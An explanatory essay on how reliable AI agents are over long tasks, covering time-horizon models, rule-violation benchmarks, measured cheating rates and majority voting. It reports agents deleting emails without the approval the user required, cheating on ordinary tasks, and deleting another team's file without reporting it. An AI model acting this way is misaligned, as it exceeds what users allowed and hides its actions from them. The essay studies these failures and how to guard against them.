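METR, a research organization, measures the length of the tasks that agents can complete, where length means the time a person needs. An agent's *50% time horizon* is the length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a very simple rule fitted METR's data on 170 tasks, mostly in software and related fields. The rule is that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. If h is its 50% horizon, then

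P(success on a task of length t) = 2^(−t/h)

The horizon for 50% success then acts like a radioactive half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord calculated that the horizon for 99% success is about 1/70 as long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which would give it a 99% horizon of about 51 seconds. By the same rule, a 99% chance of getting through a year without failing requires a half-life of about 70 years.

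Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that the agents of the time weren't very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

#### Whether the failure rate falls during a task

Ord changed his mind in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with Weibull curves, which let the failure rate rise or fall during a task:

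P(success on a task of length t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here, s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for people.

Other explanations fit too. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like the rating of an opponent at chess. In the simplest version, the odds of success are h to t. The three curves agree at the 50% horizon but nowhere else. For an agent with a horizon of one hour, they give:

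| Rule | Longest task with 99% success | Chance of success on a ten-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 52 seconds | 0.1% |
| Weibull with k = 0.6 | 3 seconds | 6% |
| Difficulty rating | 36 seconds | 9% |

The analysis that changed Ord's mind also compared the Weibull curve with the one METR uses. The two fitted the data about equally well but gave 99% horizons that differed by a factor of 20. Ord concluded that nobody really knows these horizons. For a plant that needs reliability far above 99%, extrapolating any of the curves would be guesswork.

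If an agent's failure rate fell during a run, the total risk might stay finite. METR's curves don't establish that it falls, because a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce a falling rate even if the agent never improves during a task. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a 10% chance of failure every minute, and the other half are easy, with a 0.1% chance. Among runs still going, the failure rate falls from about 5% in the first minute to about 0.12% after an hour, because by then nearly all the hard tasks have failed.

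Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this mixing of tasks can hide even a rising failure rate. A success curve of the usual shape can come from tasks whose failure rates fall, stay level or rise, so fitting the same curve more closely can't show which of these is happening.

Repeated runs of the same task help show whether the failure rate changes during the task. If the rate is constant, two runs are as likely to both succeed as one run of a task twice as long. If the rate rises, the second half of the longer task is riskier than the first, so two runs are as likely to both succeed as one run of a task less than twice as long. Zhao made this comparison on two releases of METR's data, with 41,629 and 24,008 runs.

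In the main analyses, no model showed significant evidence of a falling failure rate. For the five strongest models in the older release, the results suggested a rising one. In the newer release, the result depended on whether METR had timed people doing the tasks or estimated the times. The method also assumes that repeated runs of the same task are independent. Even if the rise is real, it may occur because mistakes build up during a task or because longer tasks get harder faster for AI than for people. Researchers would have to run the same task at several lengths to tell these explanations apart.

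The time a task takes humans is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. So an engineer can't convert a horizon into a risk per step by dividing up the minutes.

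### How often agents break a rule

*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* measures safety failures more directly. In one example, a user asks an agent to clean up an inbox but to get approval before deleting any email. The agent complies. Much later, after an ordinary conversation about other things, the user asks it to resume the job but doesn't repeat the rule, and the agent starts deleting emails without approval.

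The paper's benchmark has 103 such scenarios, covering email, finance, files, calendars and devices, network requests and scripts. Each scenario comes with a short or long history, and the rule is repeated at the end or left in the earlier conversation. Nobody tries to trick the agent. A run counts as unsafe if the agent breaks the rule at any point, even if it repairs the damage afterwards, which suits a guarantee against irreversible harm.

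Over five repetitions of each scenario, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the task unsafely in 12.4% of runs when the rule appeared only in a long history. The rate was 1.0% when the user repeated the rule after a long history, and also 1.0% with a short history, whether or not the user repeated it. A stricter measure counts only cases in which the model broke the rule after a long history but completed the matching task safely when reminded. That rate was 11.5% for GPT-5.5 (95% confidence interval 6.4% to 17.1%) and ranged from 6.8% to 27.8% across seven models.

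The "long" histories contained only about 6,000 tokens, or roughly 4,500 words. If an agent had an independent 12.4% chance of breaking a rule each time it resumed a job, it would probably break one at least once in six jobs.

The paper also tests a two-layer guard. A language model extracts safety rules from the conversation, stores them and puts the relevant ones back into the prompt. A fixed program then checks each proposed action against these rules before it takes effect. With this guard, GPT-5.5 broke no rules in 515 runs, and the share of tasks it completed safely rose from 76.3% to 94.0%.

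The risk could still be above zero. If the 515 runs were independent, the rule of three would limit the failure rate to about 0.6%. But they were five repetitions of 103 scenarios, and repetitions of the same scenario may turn out alike. If they always did, the runs would count as only 103 independent trials, and the limit would be 2.9%. Over 100 resumed jobs, the chance of at least one failure would be about 44% at the first limit and about 95% at the second. Neither limit applies to jobs unlike those in the benchmark.

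The results for other models are another reason for caution. With the guard, two more had no violations, but the other four still had violation rates of 0.2% to 3.3% on the strict measure. The fixed program can enforce only the rules that the language model has found and matched to the task.

#### Cheating on ordinary work

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that in December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the 20 models, 0.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs. The rate was 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 62.8%, the highest, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

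Some of this cheating only fools whoever is scoring the task, but some of it does damage. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

Gray Swan warns that agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day, so a rate that looks small still leads to frequent dishonesty. If an agent had an independent 0.8% chance of cheating on each run, it would be more likely than not to have cheated at least once after 87 runs. At 4.1%, it would take 17 runs.

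These rates also depend heavily on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs in Gray Swan's test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that the same model had a rate of 11% on CheatBench, a benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, and that this was the lowest rate there. So an upper limit for the chemical plant would have to come from tests that resemble work at a chemical plant.

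### Repetition and voting

An agent can make fewer mistakes by working out each decision several times and taking a vote. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a majority of three is wrong only if at least two of the answers are:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

Over the plant's 365,000 decisions a year, that would still leave about 109 mistakes. A more efficient method is to keep collecting answers until one leads by k votes.

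Suppose there are only two possible answers and each vote is wrong with probability e, where e is below 50%. Any sequence of votes that the wrong answer wins has a mirror image, with every vote reversed, that the right answer wins. The first sequence has k more wrong votes than right ones, and its mirror image has k more right than wrong. The first is therefore less likely by a factor of ((1 − e)/e)^k. Since this is true of every such pair,

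P(the wrong answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − e)/e)^k)

With e at 1%, a lead of two votes reduces the error rate to about one in 10,000, and each further vote divides it by about 99. To keep the total chance of error over T decisions at or below a small limit Δ, the lead must be about

k ≈ ln(T/Δ) / ln((1 − e)/e)

rounded up. For a year at the plant and a 1% limit, a lead of four is enough and gives a total of about 0.4%. It takes only slightly more than four votes per decision on average. A run a thousand times as long needs a lead of six. So if errors are independent, reliability over very long runs is cheap.

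#### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Language models that tried to write out whole solutions had previously failed after at most a few hundred moves.

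Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each call received the general strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new positions. The program discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, since these often came from confused reasoning. It accepted a move once that move was three votes ahead of any other.

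The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. If each vote is wrong one time in 1,000, which is about the measured rate, a run without voting would average more than 1,000 mistakes. By the formula, requiring a lead of two votes gives about a 35% chance of a perfect run, and a lead of three gives 99.9%.

This is a striking level of reliability, but the task was unusually well suited to achieving it. Every position had one correct next move, and the prompt supplied the strategy and all the information the model needed to find that move. Meyerson and colleagues present the experiment as a test of carrying out a plan, and largely leave the harder problem of producing the plan to future work.

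#### When the votes share a mistake

Errors weren't fully independent even here. Meyerson and colleagues counted the moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent, there would have been one or two such moves at most, but they found many more when they accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding these answers removed some of the shared errors. One move still took 18 rounds of voting, for no apparent reason.

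METR's data show the same tendency on realistic tasks. Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian found that an AI system's repeated runs of a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If the runs were independent, this would have happened in about 60% of cases. Because the runs usually agree, taking a vote among them adds little.

Suppose half of the 1% error rate comes from situations in which every vote is wrong, and half from independent slips. A majority of three then lowers the error rate only to about 0.51%, compared with 0.03% if all errors were independent. More votes remove the remaining slips but none of the shared errors. In situations where a wrong answer is the most common one, more votes make it more likely to win.

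Suppose that in one situation in a million at the plant, most of the agent's votes are wrong. Over 365,000 decisions, the agent has about a 31% chance of meeting at least one such situation, regardless of how many votes it takes. To show by testing that these situations are rare enough, the engineers would have to check the winning answer in about 110 million representative situations. Voting can reduce the error rate far below that of a single answer, but under the rule of three, it takes just as many tests to show that the rate is below a given limit.

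Meyerson and colleagues suggest using different models or differently worded prompts, which might share fewer errors. They also argue that small agents with narrow jobs would be easier to audit and less able to collude. But if all the votes come from one model that favors a dangerous shortcut, they may all go to that shortcut.

#### When the action can't be repeated

Voting also has to happen before the action. An agent can ask a hundred times whether to open a valve, but it can't open the valve three times and keep the majority result. In the Towers of Hanoi, the program could discard a bad answer without moving a disk. At the plant, some answers depend on information the agent gets only by acting, such as how the reactor responds to a little more feed.

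Voting on what to do does not remove the risk of the chosen action. If the best available valve setting has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an explosion, the agent takes that chance even when every vote is correct.
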